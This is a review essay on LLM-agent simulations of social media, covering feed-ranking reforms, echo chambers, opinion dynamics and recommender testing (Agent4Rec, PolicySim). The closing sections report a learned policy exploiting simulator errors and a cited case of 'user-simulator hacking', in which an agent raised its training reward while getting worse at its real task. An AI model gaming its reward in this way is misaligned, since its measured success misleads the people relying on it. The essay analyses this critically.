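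Chronological order made the largest difference to inequality, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. If a tenth of users shared most of the followers equally and everyone else shared the rest equally, this would mean that the top tenth's share fell from 93% to 61%.

The stronger link between partisanship and influence is harder to interpret. Agents may pay more attention to politics when popularity no longer guides what they see. But the correlation could also rise even if strong partisans' advantage stays the same, because it depends on both how many extra followers partisanship brings and how much follower counts vary for other reasons. If strong partisans had the same small advantage under both feeds, but chronological order halved the overall spread in follower counts, the correlation would double from 0.11 to 0.22. Comparing how many extra followers strong partisans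 get under each feed would be a better way to judge whether the reform rewards extremism.

With bridging, the average moved only from -0.84 to -0.74, which means that the share of ties crossing party lines rose from 8% to 13%. One of the five baseline runs also reached -0.74 with no reform. The improvement may still be real, since averages can differ even when some individual runs overlap, but five runs are too few to say much about its size.

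Hiding biographies did not make the network more politically mixed. It should have if agents relied on profiles to find their own side, so they could evidently tell which side others were on from posts alone. That may be easier on this platform than on a real one, because LLM agents with political personas tend to make their politics obvious. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* also found, on the same platform, that removing party identity from the personas increased cross-party following among Republican agents. Hiding social statistics left the overall pattern unchanged, but agents followed and reposted slightly more without follower counts, which they had often cited as a sign of influence when explaining their choices.

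Larooij and Törnberg's tests don't show the most that re-ranking could do, because each new ranking rule affected only half of the feed, and a company could apply a rule to all of it. They nevertheless describe their reforms as upper bounds, because each is more extreme than a real platform would be likely to adopt and they didn't account for users enjoying the platform less. On this view, a milder version of a reform that achieves little would achieve even less.

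A simulation can also hide a feed's effect by limiting what agents can do. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares a chronological feed of followed accounts with two recommendation systems. The recommenders increased engagement, but agents were already taking more than 15 actions per session on a feed of ten posts, close to the maximum the program allowed, so engagement had little room to rise. When the researchers pushed agents towards more realistic behaviour, the differences between the feeds shrank or disappeared. A small effect may therefore reflect the limits of the simulated platform as much as a weak change to the feed.

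### Did the problems arise without an algorithm?

Press reports mostly presented the baseline as a platform with no algorithm. Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI* said it had no recommended posts and no algorithms to help users discover content, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The curious social network experiment populated entirely by chatbots* said it had no suggested posts or algorithm deciding what users see. heise online's *Social media won't get any better without algorithms* went further, reporting that the study had shown algorithms were not to blame. The journalists had some basis for this, since Larooij and Törnberg write in their discussion that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization.

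That description doesn't fit the baseline feed, because half of its posts are popular ones from accounts the agent doesn't follow. The rule that picks those posts is a simple recommendation policy. It also creates a feedback loop, because a post with many reposts reaches more agents, who can then repost it.

The baseline does lack personalization. The program doesn't use an agent's past behaviour to pick posts that match its politics, as the "filter bubble" theory of echo chambers supposes feeds do. Partisan camps therefore formed without a personalized feed. This doesn't rule out a role for engagement ranking, which is what many critics of social media have in mind when they complain about algorithms.

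The chronological condition is more useful here because it removes popularity from the choice of outside posts. If engagement ranking caused all three problems, all three should have faded. Inequality fell sharply, so engagement ranking caused much of it on this platform. The partisan camps largely remained, which is a reason to look elsewhere for their source. The link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

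Even the chronological feed relies partly on an algorithm, since half of its posts come from strangers and are chosen for being recent. A stricter test would show agents only what the accounts they follow have posted or reposted, in chronological order. Experiments that gave real users chronological feeds offer a separate check.

Törnberg's later paper, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025), makes a cleaner case that camps can form without an algorithm. It uses an agent-based model without LLMs, inspired by Schelling's work on segregation. Its users have no preference for like-minded company, and they leave a community only when nearly everyone around them disagrees with them. Suppose the limit is more than 90% disagreement, and a community has 18 Democrats and 3 Republicans. Each Republican disagrees with 18 of the other 20 members,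 or exactly 90%, and stays. If one Republican then leaves for an unrelated reason, the other two each disagree with 18 of 19, or about 95%, so they leave too. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg finds that such cascades can turn mixed communities into highly uniform ones.

This model supports the claim about possible causes better than the LLM simulation does, because it contains no popularity ranking and it is easy to see why the camps form. But it describes people leaving communities, which is closer to quitting a forum than to scrolling through a feed. It also can't show how often real echo chambers form this way.

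Gizmodo also raised a good objection to the idea that LLM agents could ever show what happens without algorithms. The models learned from text that people wrote online, much of it on platforms that already rewarded engagement. If people there learned to repost whatever flatters their own side, the agents may have learned to do the same. Removing the algorithm from the simulated platform wouldn't remove the influence of real algorithms on the training data. A researcher could give the agents different habits and check whether the camps still form, but this would be only a partial test because every LLM comes from a world with feed algorithms.

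Some of the coverage also described things the study didn't measure. In its full headline, Gizmodo said the bots ended up "at war", although they couldn't reply to one another. The article also reported that hiding biographies made the partisan divide worse, whereas Larooij and Törnberg describe the main patterns as largely unchanged. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, wrote that chronological order "floated extreme content to the top". A chronological feed orders posts only by age, so it can't do that. Under chronological order, the statistical link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

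### Two meanings of bridging

"Bridging" refers to quite different rules in the two studies. In the 2023 study, a post rises when its author's political opponents like it, while in the 2025 study it rises when a program finds signs of qualities such as empathy and reasoning in its text, regardless of who likes it.

A Democrat's careful, compassionate post defending abortion rights could score very well on empathy and reasoning without getting any likes from Republicans. A Republican's joke about a terrible baseball game could get likes from thirty Democrats without containing an argument. The 2025 rule would rank the abortion post above the joke, while the 2023 rule would do the reverse. If agents then repost whatever they agree with, the abortion post will spread mostly among Democrats, and the follower network will stay divided however thoughtful the post is.

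The text score may also help explain why attention became more concentrated. Because the score depends on a post's wording, a high-scoring post can keep its advantage however readers respond. A few such posts could fill the outside half of many agents' feeds. Ranking by likes can also concentrate attention, but a post needs to keep getting likes from opponents.

A rule based on likes is slow to pick up new posts, and organized groups could try to game it by liking posts insincerely. The 2023 simulation couldn't reveal such gaming because its prompt told the agents to like only messages they endorsed and felt positive about. A text score works as soon as somebody posts, but it rewards a style of writing that people can imitate.

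*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a project that tested feeds on real users, includes a rule in which an LLM judges whether both average Republicans and average Democrats would find a political post valuable, interesting and engaging. Like the 2025 version, the rule uses the post's text, but it is meant to predict approval from both sides, which is closer to the aim of the 2023 version. It would probably reject the abortion post if the LLM predicted Republicans' reactions correctly.

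Gizmodo blurred these differences when it said that the researchers had earlier succeeded by "amplifying opposing views". The 2023 feed amplified only posts that opponents liked. When Törnberg and colleagues opened the feed to popular posts from everyone, toxicity rose.

Several other differences could explain the contrasting results. The 2023 index of 0.33 describes comments, while the 2025 index of -0.74 describes follower ties, and commenting on an opponent's post takes much less commitment than following that person. Agents in the earlier study had to reply to one thread in their feed, so a feed full of opponents' posts would almost guarantee cross-party comments. The 2023 rule also controlled the whole feed, while the 2025 rule controlled only half of it, and the studies used different underlying models. The later study doesn't refute the earlier one. Running the 2023 rule on the 2025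 platform, with everything else held constant, would show how much the definition of bridging matters.

### The researchers' own reservations

Törnberg and colleagues present their findings as tentative. They worry that LLMs may represent some groups badly, such as rural Republicans without broadband. They considered training each agent on a real individual's posts, which might help but raises ethical problems. They also defend the model's simplicity, arguing that every added detail makes it harder to work out what caused a result.

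Larooij and Törnberg also present their study as a starting point. They could not say whether people would want to use the reformed platforms, and they acknowledge that LLMs are hard to interpret and carry social biases. They argue that they aimed to reproduce large-scale patterns rather than match each person's behaviour precisely, and that a conventional model would struggle to represent both the content of posts and the growth of the network. Törnberg conceded to Ars Technica, in remarks quoted by Tangermann, that LLMs are not a "perfect solution", but argued that they capture human behaviour more plausibly.

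That defence works better for the proposed mechanism than for the conclusions about the reforms. Reposts can plausibly build partisan networks even if the agents are only roughly like people. But whether a reform would result in 13% or 30% of ties crossing party lines depends on exactly how readily users repost and follow their opponents, and small errors in that behaviour could build up over 10,000 steps. Larooij and Törnberg could explore only a limited range of settings because each run took several hours.

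## Simulated tests of recommendation and opinion change

In the ranking experiments, the agents' political views were fixed by their personas, so a new feed could change whom agents liked or followed but not what they believed. Other researchers let agents change their minds. In several of their simulations, agents' opinions move apart, and recommendations that favour like-minded users move them further apart. In others, agents drift towards agreement even when they start far apart. Neither result is good evidence about real recommendation algorithms until researchers can explain why they differ.

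### New connections or extra readers

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues simulate 100 agents who discuss remote work. Each agent has a fixed level of stubbornness and an opinion on an 11-level scale from -1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour). At each of 200 steps, the program picks one agent to post, usually one of the more active ones, and the LLM writes a short post that fits the agent's opinion. The program delivers the post to all the agent's connections. For each reader, it gives the LLM the post, the reader's opinion and stubbornness, and whether the author is a connection. The LLM then picks the reader's new opinion on the same scale.

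The researchers test recommendations of new connections by adding 200 links to the network before the run, and recommendations of single posts by showing each post to four extra users. Each kind raises the average audience of a post from about five users to about nine.

Each kind uses the same two methods for choosing users. One divides the number of connections two users share by the number of different connections they have in total. If Ana knows Ben, Carla and Dev, and Eve knows Carla, Dev and Finn, they share two out of four, for a score of 0.5. The other method simulates a walker that starts at one user and moves from connection to connection, with a 15% chance of returning to the start at each step. The walker is more likely to move between users with similar opinions, and users score higher the more often it visits them. If it is at a user with an opinion of +0.6, who has one connection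 at +0.8 and another at -0.6, it would choose the first about 69% of the time.

The shared-connections score ignores opinions, but users with many shared connections still tend to agree because the researchers gave members of the same network cluster similar starting opinions.

After 200 steps with no recommendation, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64, out of a maximum of 1. Recommendation raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, with the smallest increase when new connections were chosen by shared neighbours and the largest when single posts were shown to users chosen by the walk. The average distance from neutral was 0.80 without recommendation and 0.10 to 0.12 higher with it. These increases were all statistically significant over 10 runs, in which every condition started from the same network and opinions. Most of the polarization arose without any recommendation, since the starting opinions were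 roughly bell-shaped, with only the most extreme at the end of the scale, and their variance was probably below 0.25.

Some of the effect also comes from agents reading more. The researchers tested this by stopping each run once it had delivered as many posts as the run without recommendation, which took about 113 steps on average. The increases in variance then shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, and the researchers report no significance tests for these smaller differences. Adding more recommendations generally made opinions spread faster, but very large numbers sometimes lowered the final variance, perhaps because the recommendations began to reach agents on the other side.

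The pattern held up fairly well in other set-ups. On a network of five clusters, recommendation raised the variance by 0.07 to 0.14. Recommendation also raised the variance in most combinations of three LLMs and four topics (the original one, online study, public transport and online shopping). None of these topics is a heated political issue.

The prompt for updating opinions is a bigger concern. It states that an agreeing post can move a reader to a more extreme version of the same view, and that a strongly opposing post can provoke resistance and push the reader further away. It doesn't require either reaction and says that one post usually changes little. But in a separate test of single updates, a more moderate post from the reader's own side made the reader more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases, depending on the LLM, and a post from the opposite side pushed the reader further away in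 27% to 40%. Neither shift would occur if the agents simply averaged the opinions they encountered.

Every condition used the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why recommendation made a difference. But it may explain why the difference was an increase. If agents only moved towards what they read, more reading would tend to bring them together. Rerunning the comparison without the two suggestions in the prompt would test this.

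The agents also have no memory, so the tenth post making the same argument can affect them as much as the first. Unlike real users, they accept every suggested connection and read every recommended post. These simplifications make it easier to compare the two kinds of recommendation, but they probably exaggerate the effect either would have on a real platform.

### Networks that agents choose for themselves

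In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents more control over whom they hear from. Each network has 1,000 agents, who discuss either political parties, gun control or an abortion ban. The agents have no age, job or other background, only an opinion on a five-point scale from left to right. At the start, 40% are neutral and few are at either end.

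In each round, an agent first writes down reasons for its opinion. It decides whether to talk to a given partner, and if it declines, the program assigns it a new partner at random. The agent writes a message to persuade its partner, and the two stay linked so they can talk again. Finally, each agent reads the messages from its links and reports its opinion again. The main runs use GPT-3.5, but Piao and colleagues report that agents also polarized with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3.

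The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on the parties, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the agents who left the middle formed camps on both sides. The agents were not prompted to prefer their own side, but they described those who shared their views more favourably and increasingly avoided opponents. The share of conversations within the same camp rose to between 2.5 and 5 times its starting level, ending between 48.5% and 88.3%.

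Agents who talked mostly to their own side also heard more arguments for what they already believed. Agents tended to become more extreme when their like-minded contacts were more extreme than they were, and those who polarized had collected more supporting arguments over time. This fits an older theory in which people move apart because each side keeps hearing new arguments for its own view, even if the sides don't dislike each other.

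The left-leaning camp was larger at first. To find out why, the researchers paired agents who already agreed. After a single conversation, some right-leaning agents switched to the left, while no left-leaning agents switched to the right. Since both partners had the same opinion, persuasion can't explain the switch. The researchers then had agents check their messages and opinions for consistency and rewrite them if necessary. The two camps became balanced, and polarization remained. Piao and colleagues conclude that the camps come from interaction and not from the model's political bias. But the check may also have made agents hold their opinions more firmly, which would itself make agreement less likely.

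They then tried five interventions on a network that had already polarized over the parties. Each lasted five rounds.

| Intervention | What changes | Fall in average distance from neutral | Conversations within the same camp (48% without intervention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random contact | Agents talk to random partners | About 3% | 28% |
| Moderate opponents | Agents hear only from moderates on the other side | About 2% | 0% |
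| Seeking diversity | The prompt tells agents to talk to people with different views | About 0.5% | 47% |
| Open-mindedness | The prompt tells agents to be open to persuasion | 11.8% | 45% |
| Neutral influencers | New influencers send everyone neutral messages | 8.8% | 44% |

Changing whom agents talked to had little effect on their opinions, even when they no longer heard from their own side. Instructing agents to be open-minded worked best, but this mostly shows that the LLM follows instructions, and a platform cannot instruct its users this way. Neutral influencers, which are closer to something a platform could try, lowered polarization by 28.5% in a separate experiment with 100 agents.

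The ranking of the interventions is less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. The tests treat six consecutive time steps from the same simulated network as independent observations, so they can't show whether another run would give the same order. Five rounds may also be too few for new contacts to change many opinions.

Piao and colleagues have become more careful about what their results imply for people. Their preprint, *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), said that the strategies could be "readily transferred to human communication" and suggested deploying neutral bots. The journal version drops "human-like" from the title and describes the intervention results as hypotheses to test.

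### Similar, random and opposing views

Chenxi Wang and colleagues published another simulation of echo chambers, *Decoding Echo Chambers*, in 2025. Their agents, connected in a fixed network, read the views of like-minded neighbours and update their beliefs once a day from short-term and long-term memories. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* describes an attempt to rebuild this simulation and then change one part at a time.

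The reproduction worked best on a network in which a few agents have many connections. Wang and colleagues had reported a rise of 0.584 in the variance of beliefs, and the average rise over five new runs was 0.590. Agents also became more like their neighbours in both versions. The match was poorer on other networks. On a random network, the variance rose by 0.460, compared with 0.936 in the original. Running the original code again also gave different numbers, so the new software is unlikely to be the only reason for the differences.

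The researchers then changed which neighbours' views agents could see. All three versions used the same network and started with a variance of about 2.13.

| Views shown | Final variance | Final correlation between agents and their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Opposing | 1.80 | 0.41 |

Showing agents similar views raised the variance by 28%, while showing them opposing views lowered it by 16%, so the recommendation policy determined whether they moved apart or together. This looks quite different from Piao and colleagues' result, where hearing only from moderate opponents changed opinions by about 2%. Timing may explain much of the difference. The EASE study changed what agents saw from the start, whereas Piao and colleagues waited until the camps had formed. It may be easier to prevent camps than to break them up, but nobody has tested this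 by making the same change at different times in one of these simulations.

The correlation between agents' opinions and those of their neighbours rose from about -0.20 to similar levels in all three versions, even when agents saw only opposing views. If every agent moved halfway to neutral, the variance of opinions would fall by three-quarters, but the correlation would not change. A policy can therefore make disagreements milder and still leave the network sorted into groups.

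In another version, agents could post, reply, like and repost, as on Twitter, and the variance rose further, to 2.99. Much of this rise depended on details of the prompt and memory. When the researchers stopped reminding agents of their previous opinion, the final variance was 2.70. When they also replaced the elaborate memory with a simpler one, it was 2.39. Together, the two changes removed about 70% of the rise, although the network and the platform stayed the same.

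### Agents that drift towards agreement

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) got nearly the opposite result in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. They used 10 agents and 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet and the other reacted in words. A separate language model then scored the reaction from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The starting opinions were spread evenly over this scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1.49).

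When the claim was false, the average opinion fell to -1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60. When it was true, the average rose to 0.52 and the standard deviation fell to 0.66. The agents therefore moved closer together and towards the facts, more strongly when the claim was false. In one run, all 10 agents started convinced that global warming was a hoax, and they still ended at -1.3. This can't happen in simple averaging models, because opinions never leave their starting range.

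Social influence may have contributed little to the agents' shift towards the truth. When Chuang and colleagues repeatedly asked agents for their opinions without letting them talk to anyone, the answers still tended to move that way. The LLM seems to have gradually stopped answering as someone who denies climate change.

To make the agents more stubborn, the researchers added an instruction to favour confirming evidence. The strong version told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. With this instruction, the final standard deviation of opinions was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. Chuang and colleagues call this fragmentation, and it matches the predictions of older rule-based models. But the opinions had started with a standard deviation of 1.49, so the instruction mostly kept agents from converging and did little to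 drive them apart.

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, found a similar pull on topics without a factual answer. They gave 50 agents starting opinions on gun control and abortion taken from real Reddit comments. After every step, the program linked each agent to the five others whose current opinions were closest to that agent's original one. When an LLM played all the agents, the variance in opinions ended at 0.26 on gun control and 0.35 on abortion. When the agents instead averaged their neighbours' opinions with their own original opinion, it ended at 0.62 and 0.58. Clusters of like-minded agents formed in both cases, so echo chambers can form in a network without disagreement growing.

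### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Main LLM | Whom agents hear from | How opinion is recorded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | Connections and recommended users | LLM picks one of 11 levels | Opinions spread out |
| Piao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Partners they choose to keep | Agent picks one of five levels | Two camps |
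| *EASE* | GPT-4o-mini | Neighbours with similar views | Agent reports its belief | Opinions spread out |
| Chuang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Random partners | Another model scores a written reaction | Agreement near the facts |
| Jiang and colleagues | Phi-4 | The five agents closest to their original view | Another model scores a written opinion | Opinions draw closer |

Part of the conflict is over what "polarization" means. Piao and colleagues measure it as the average distance from neutral, which can't distinguish two opposed camps from one extreme camp. Chuang and colleagues' agents began at an average distance of 1.2. After they discussed false claims, their average opinion was -1.33, so their average distance was at least 1.33. By Piao and colleagues' measure, these agents became more polarized while coming to agree with one another. The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the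 conflict, because Piao and colleagues also found agents on both sides.

Differences in whom agents meet are the explanation with the best experimental support. When Piao and colleagues replaced the self-chosen network with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate, which is much closer to what Chuang and colleagues saw with random partners. The exposure test in the EASE study also supports this explanation, and *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that agents became more extreme when they talked within an echo chamber. Whom agents meet is also the factor that a recommendation policy controls most directly. But it can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues' agents drew closer even though they mostly heard from agents near their original view, and in the EASE study the variance rose even when agents saw random neighbours.

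Instructions also affect how agents' opinions change. Chuang and colleagues turned agreement into lasting disagreement by adding a sentence or two of instructions, and Piao and colleagues found more polarization when they gave more agents a tendency towards confirmation bias. In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' test of single updates, the chance that a GPT-4.1-mini agent would change its opinion fell from 72% with the least stubborn description to 37% with the most stubborn. But agents in Piao and colleagues' main runs formed camps without any instruction to be biased, so polarization doesn't require one.

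Topic doesn't seem to determine whether agents converge, though it may affect how strongly the LLM pulls them in one direction. Chuang and colleagues list their reliance on factual topics as a limitation, but there is only weak evidence that agents agree on facts and divide over politics. Piao and colleagues report that their main findings also held when agents discussed whether the Earth is flat, and Jiang and colleagues' agents moved closer together on gun control and abortion.

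The underlying model can't be the only cause either, because GPT-3.5 produced two camps for Piao and colleagues and near-agreement for Chuang and colleagues. But it does affect the outcome within a given design. When the EASE researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the variance still rose, but agents no longer came to resemble their neighbours. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that DeepSeek agents drifted slightly against remote work and GPT-4.1-mini agents slightly in favour, while GPT-4o-mini agents showed no clear drift. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, agents stay tied to their initial opinions during a discussion, while in others something pulls them towards a different position, which can lie outside the group's initial range of opinions.

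The number of agents may also matter, since one group had 10 members and another had 1,000. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can strengthen or even reverse the preferences of individual LLMs, and that these effects do not grow steadily with group size. Chuang and colleagues saw similar trends with 20 agents, still a very small network.

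The way researchers record opinions has had the least testing. Jiang and colleagues score the text agents write instead of asking them to rate themselves, because earlier work found that LLMs tend towards the middle of a scale and favour round numbers. Their agents start with the scores of real Reddit comments, but every later score comes from text written by Phi-4. If Phi-4 writes more mildly than Reddit users, the measured opinions will move towards the middle even without any persuasion. Chuang and colleagues checked their scoring model against human ratings and found no systematic bias, but that shows only that the model scores the text accurately. An agent might still write a balanced reply and choose "strongly support" from a list. None of these studies appears to have recorded the same agents' opinions in both ways, although this would be one of the cheaper experiments to run.

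## Simulated users in recommender design

Engineers who build recommenders can use simulated users to try out a new version before any customer sees it. They normally compare two versions with an A/B test, in which some real users get the new version and others keep the old one. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) notes that each test takes weeks and uses engineers' time. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) proposes screening designs with simulated users first, so that only the promising ones need a live test.

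### Agent4Rec and its thousand film viewers

*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Agent4Rec, an early example built from MovieLens, a collection of people's film ratings. It has 1,000 agents played by GPT-3.5, each based on one real user. The program picks 25 films that the user has rated, and the LLM summarizes the user's tastes from them. Each agent also gets three traits. Activity is the number of films the user has rated, conformity is how close those ratings are to the average, and diversity is the number of genres they cover. The profile leaves out name, age, gender and occupation.

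The recommender shows four films per page. The agent chooses which to watch, rates them, and decides whether to see another page, up to five pages. Whether it continues depends on its satisfaction, tiredness and activity trait. At the end, the agent scores the recommender from 1 to 10 and explains the score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents' taste by giving each one 20 films, none of them used to write its profile, and asking it to pick out those its real user had rated. When the user had rated 10 of the 20, 69% of the agents' picks were correct. When the user had rated only 2, 21% were correct, although the agents still found more than three-quarters of the films users had rated.

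Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the LLM's tendency to pick about the same number of films whatever it is offered. But their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents judged films equally well in every list but had more chances to be wrong when fewer of the films were the user's. The figures imply that the agents accepted about 75% of the user's films and about 40% of the others, whatever the mix. With 10 of each, that gives about 7.5 correct picks and 4 wrong ones. With 2 of the user's films and 18 others, it gives about 1.5 correct and 7 wrong. Some of the picks counted as wrong may also be films that the user would have enjoyed but never came across.

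Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters less in their later experiments because real recommenders mostly offer suitable films. That is reasonable when comparing good recommenders, but engineers also need a simulator that can detect a bad recommender.

The agents preferred personalized recommendations. They gave random films an average satisfaction score of 2.93, popular films 3.42, and films picked by three algorithms that learn from past ratings between 3.75 and 3.85. People would probably produce the same broad order. An engineer would most want to know how the three algorithms compare, but the differences among them are too small to mean much without a measure of how the scores vary between runs.

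Some evidence also suggested that the agents' choices reflect real tastes. When the researchers added the films that agents had watched to the training data, the algorithms predicted real users' choices slightly better, by up to 4% on one standard measure. Adding the films that agents had ignored generally made the recommendations worse.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found a serious problem with the satisfaction scores. They switched low-activity users in Agent4Rec to high activity and left their other traits unchanged. The activity trait is supposed to affect how long an agent browses, but average satisfaction rose from 3.18 to 7.44. This increase is more than four times the gap that Zhang and colleagues had found between random films and the best algorithm, although Kim and colleagues used a different LLM. By contrast, more active real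 MovieLens users give lower ratings on average.

Using the same agents to test every recommender would remove some of this distortion. But the agents also reacted rather weakly to bad recommendations. When Kim and colleagues cut the number of well-matched films in a list of 20 from 10 to 2, satisfaction fell by 0.93 among high-activity agents but by only 0.12 among low-activity ones. The low-activity agents usually saw only the first page, but half of the films on it were now poor matches. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling each agent whether each page met its user's usual standard.

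Zhang and colleagues also used Agent4Rec to study filter bubbles. They divided the films into four groups, one for each round, and retrained the recommender after each round on what the agents had chosen. Over the four rounds, each agent's recommendations covered fewer genres, and the most common genre took up a growing share of them. The test did not measure whether the agents' own tastes narrowed. Retraining on consistent choices would probably narrow the recommendations for almost any simulated users, so the result is weak evidence that these agents resemble people.

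### PolicySim and its learned policy

Agent4Rec mainly tests existing recommenders. *PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to find a new recommendation policy by trial and error. In its main simulation, agents based on 924 Twitter users interested in politics discuss anti-abortion legislation after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

The agents run on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that the researchers train on real users' behaviour in two steps. They first give the model a topic and a user's profile and train it to produce what that user did, such as posting or reposting, along with the text. They then train it to prefer the user's real response to alternatives that the untrained model wrote.

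The trained agents predicted the user's action correctly 65.6% of the time, up from 60.6% before training. The standard deviations were about 20 and 27 percentage points, so the improvement is uncertain. Using either training step alone lowered accuracy to about 54%, which also suggests that some of these differences are noise.

A recommendation policy also depends on how users respond to the posts they see, which this training doesn't directly teach. The training examples pair a topic and a profile with an action, but leave out the posts the person had just seen. The model can therefore learn what a certain kind of user says about abortion, but not how that user's behaviour changes after reading an opponent's post.

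Recommended posts come from three sources: accounts the agent follows, posts that resemble its profile and past activity, and trending topics or headline news. The starting network has 302 follow links, so at least 320 of the 924 accounts have no connections. These accounts get no posts from the first source until they follow someone.

PolicySim uses a bandit algorithm to choose which posts to recommend. Such an algorithm balances options that have done well so far against others that might do better, like a gambler dividing money between the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", that has paid best and others that might pay more. Each option in PolicySim pairs one user with one post. One neural network predicts the reward from showing that post to that user, and a second estimates how far the first may be underestimating it. The program adds the two numbers and shows the posts with the highest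 totals.

Suppose pair A has a predicted reward of 0.30 and a bonus of 0.02, while pair B has a predicted reward of 0.20 and a bonus of 0.15. The algorithm chooses B because its total is 0.35, compared with 0.32 for A. If the user ignores the post, the reward is low, and both networks adjust their estimates for similar pairs. The algorithm gradually learns which kinds of users react well to which kinds of posts.

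The reward is high when a user engages with someone who holds a different view and does so without hostility:

reward = (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) × h × max(0, 1 − 4t)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the author's and reader's stances, from -1 to +1, h is a weight for the type of reaction, and t is the reaction's toxicity, from 0 to 1. Suppose the author is at +0.8, the reader is at -0.6, and the reaction has a weight of 1 and a toxicity of 0.05. The reward is 0.7 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.56. The reward is zero if the toxicity is 0.25 or more.

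This formula gives the largest rewards for contact between users at opposite extremes. A friendly exchange between users at +1 and -1 can earn five times as much as one between users at +0.2 and -0.2. If everyone moved towards the middle, the available reward would fall, so the formula doesn't reward the policy for reducing disagreement.

Huang and colleagues compared their policy with a run that had no learned intervention and with two standard bandit methods. One, epsilon-greedy, usually chooses the option that looks best but sometimes picks one at random. The other, upper confidence bound (UCB), raises the scores of options whose estimated value is uncertain.

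| Policy | Interactions across stances | Toxicity | Average stance (standard deviation) | Misinformed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned intervention | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 (0.47) | 40% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.18 (0.42) | 26% |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 (0.34) | 30% |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 (0.48) | 24% |

PolicySim did best on the first two measures. UCB produced nearly as much contact between opponents but made the platform more toxic, so it evidently matters which opponents meet and what they discuss. But the reward includes both stance distance and toxicity, so these results mainly show that the algorithm can optimize its reward.

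The stance column is more informative because the reward doesn't target any particular average stance. Under PolicySim, the average moved from 0.01 to 0.38, towards support for anti-abortion legislation. Huang and colleagues write that the policy reduced the spread of opinions, but the standard deviation in their table is 0.47 without it and 0.48 with it. In a separate comparison with another simulator, the average under PolicySim ended almost exactly neutral, so the shift may have been specific to one set-up or due to chance. A company would still want to know about this side effect before using the policy on real people.

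The last column comes from a different experiment with its own reward. A fifth of the users began by posting a false claim about gun registration, and the policy controlled how likely each user's posts were to reach others. The policy reduced the share of misinformed users from 40% to 24%, but the much simpler epsilon-greedy method reduced it to 26%. The reward counts only the fall in misinformed users, so a policy could also earn it by hiding many harmless posts. A useful evaluation would also report how many accurate posts lost readers.

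### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

Huang and colleagues tested their policy only on simulated users, in the same environment they had used to train it. That weakens the test, because optimization favors whatever earns the most reward, and some of the highest rewards come from the simulator's mistakes.

Suppose 100 possible recommendations would each earn a reward of 0.2 from real people, but the simulator's estimate for each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The recommendation with the highest simulated reward will score about 0.45 on average, but its real reward will still be 0.2. Repeating the test with the same agents won't reveal the problem because the errors will be the same.

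Errors that all the agents share can be worse. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared LLM users with 451 people and found the simulated users too uniform and cooperative. If PolicySim's agents are also too agreeable, the algorithm could learn to show people their opponents' posts even when real users would respond with insults. Toxicity would then rise among real users even though the simulated score fell.

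Engineers saw this kind of failure before LLM agents existed. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained simulated shoppers on about 400 million records from Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, and used them to train a policy for ordering search results. They found that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in the simulator and poorly on the real site. The simulator was also more accurate when the new policy resembled the old one, which is a problem when the goal is a large improvement. They therefore penalized the policy for choices far outside the usual range, and the penalized version did better on the live site. It brought in over 2% more revenue than policies trained directly on the same records. Training on simulated users can therefore work, but Shi and colleagues needed a live test to confirm that it had worked.

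*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar problem with LLM-simulated users, which it calls "user-simulator hacking". An AI agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards during training but became worse at its actual task. Making the simulated user's responses more varied helped.

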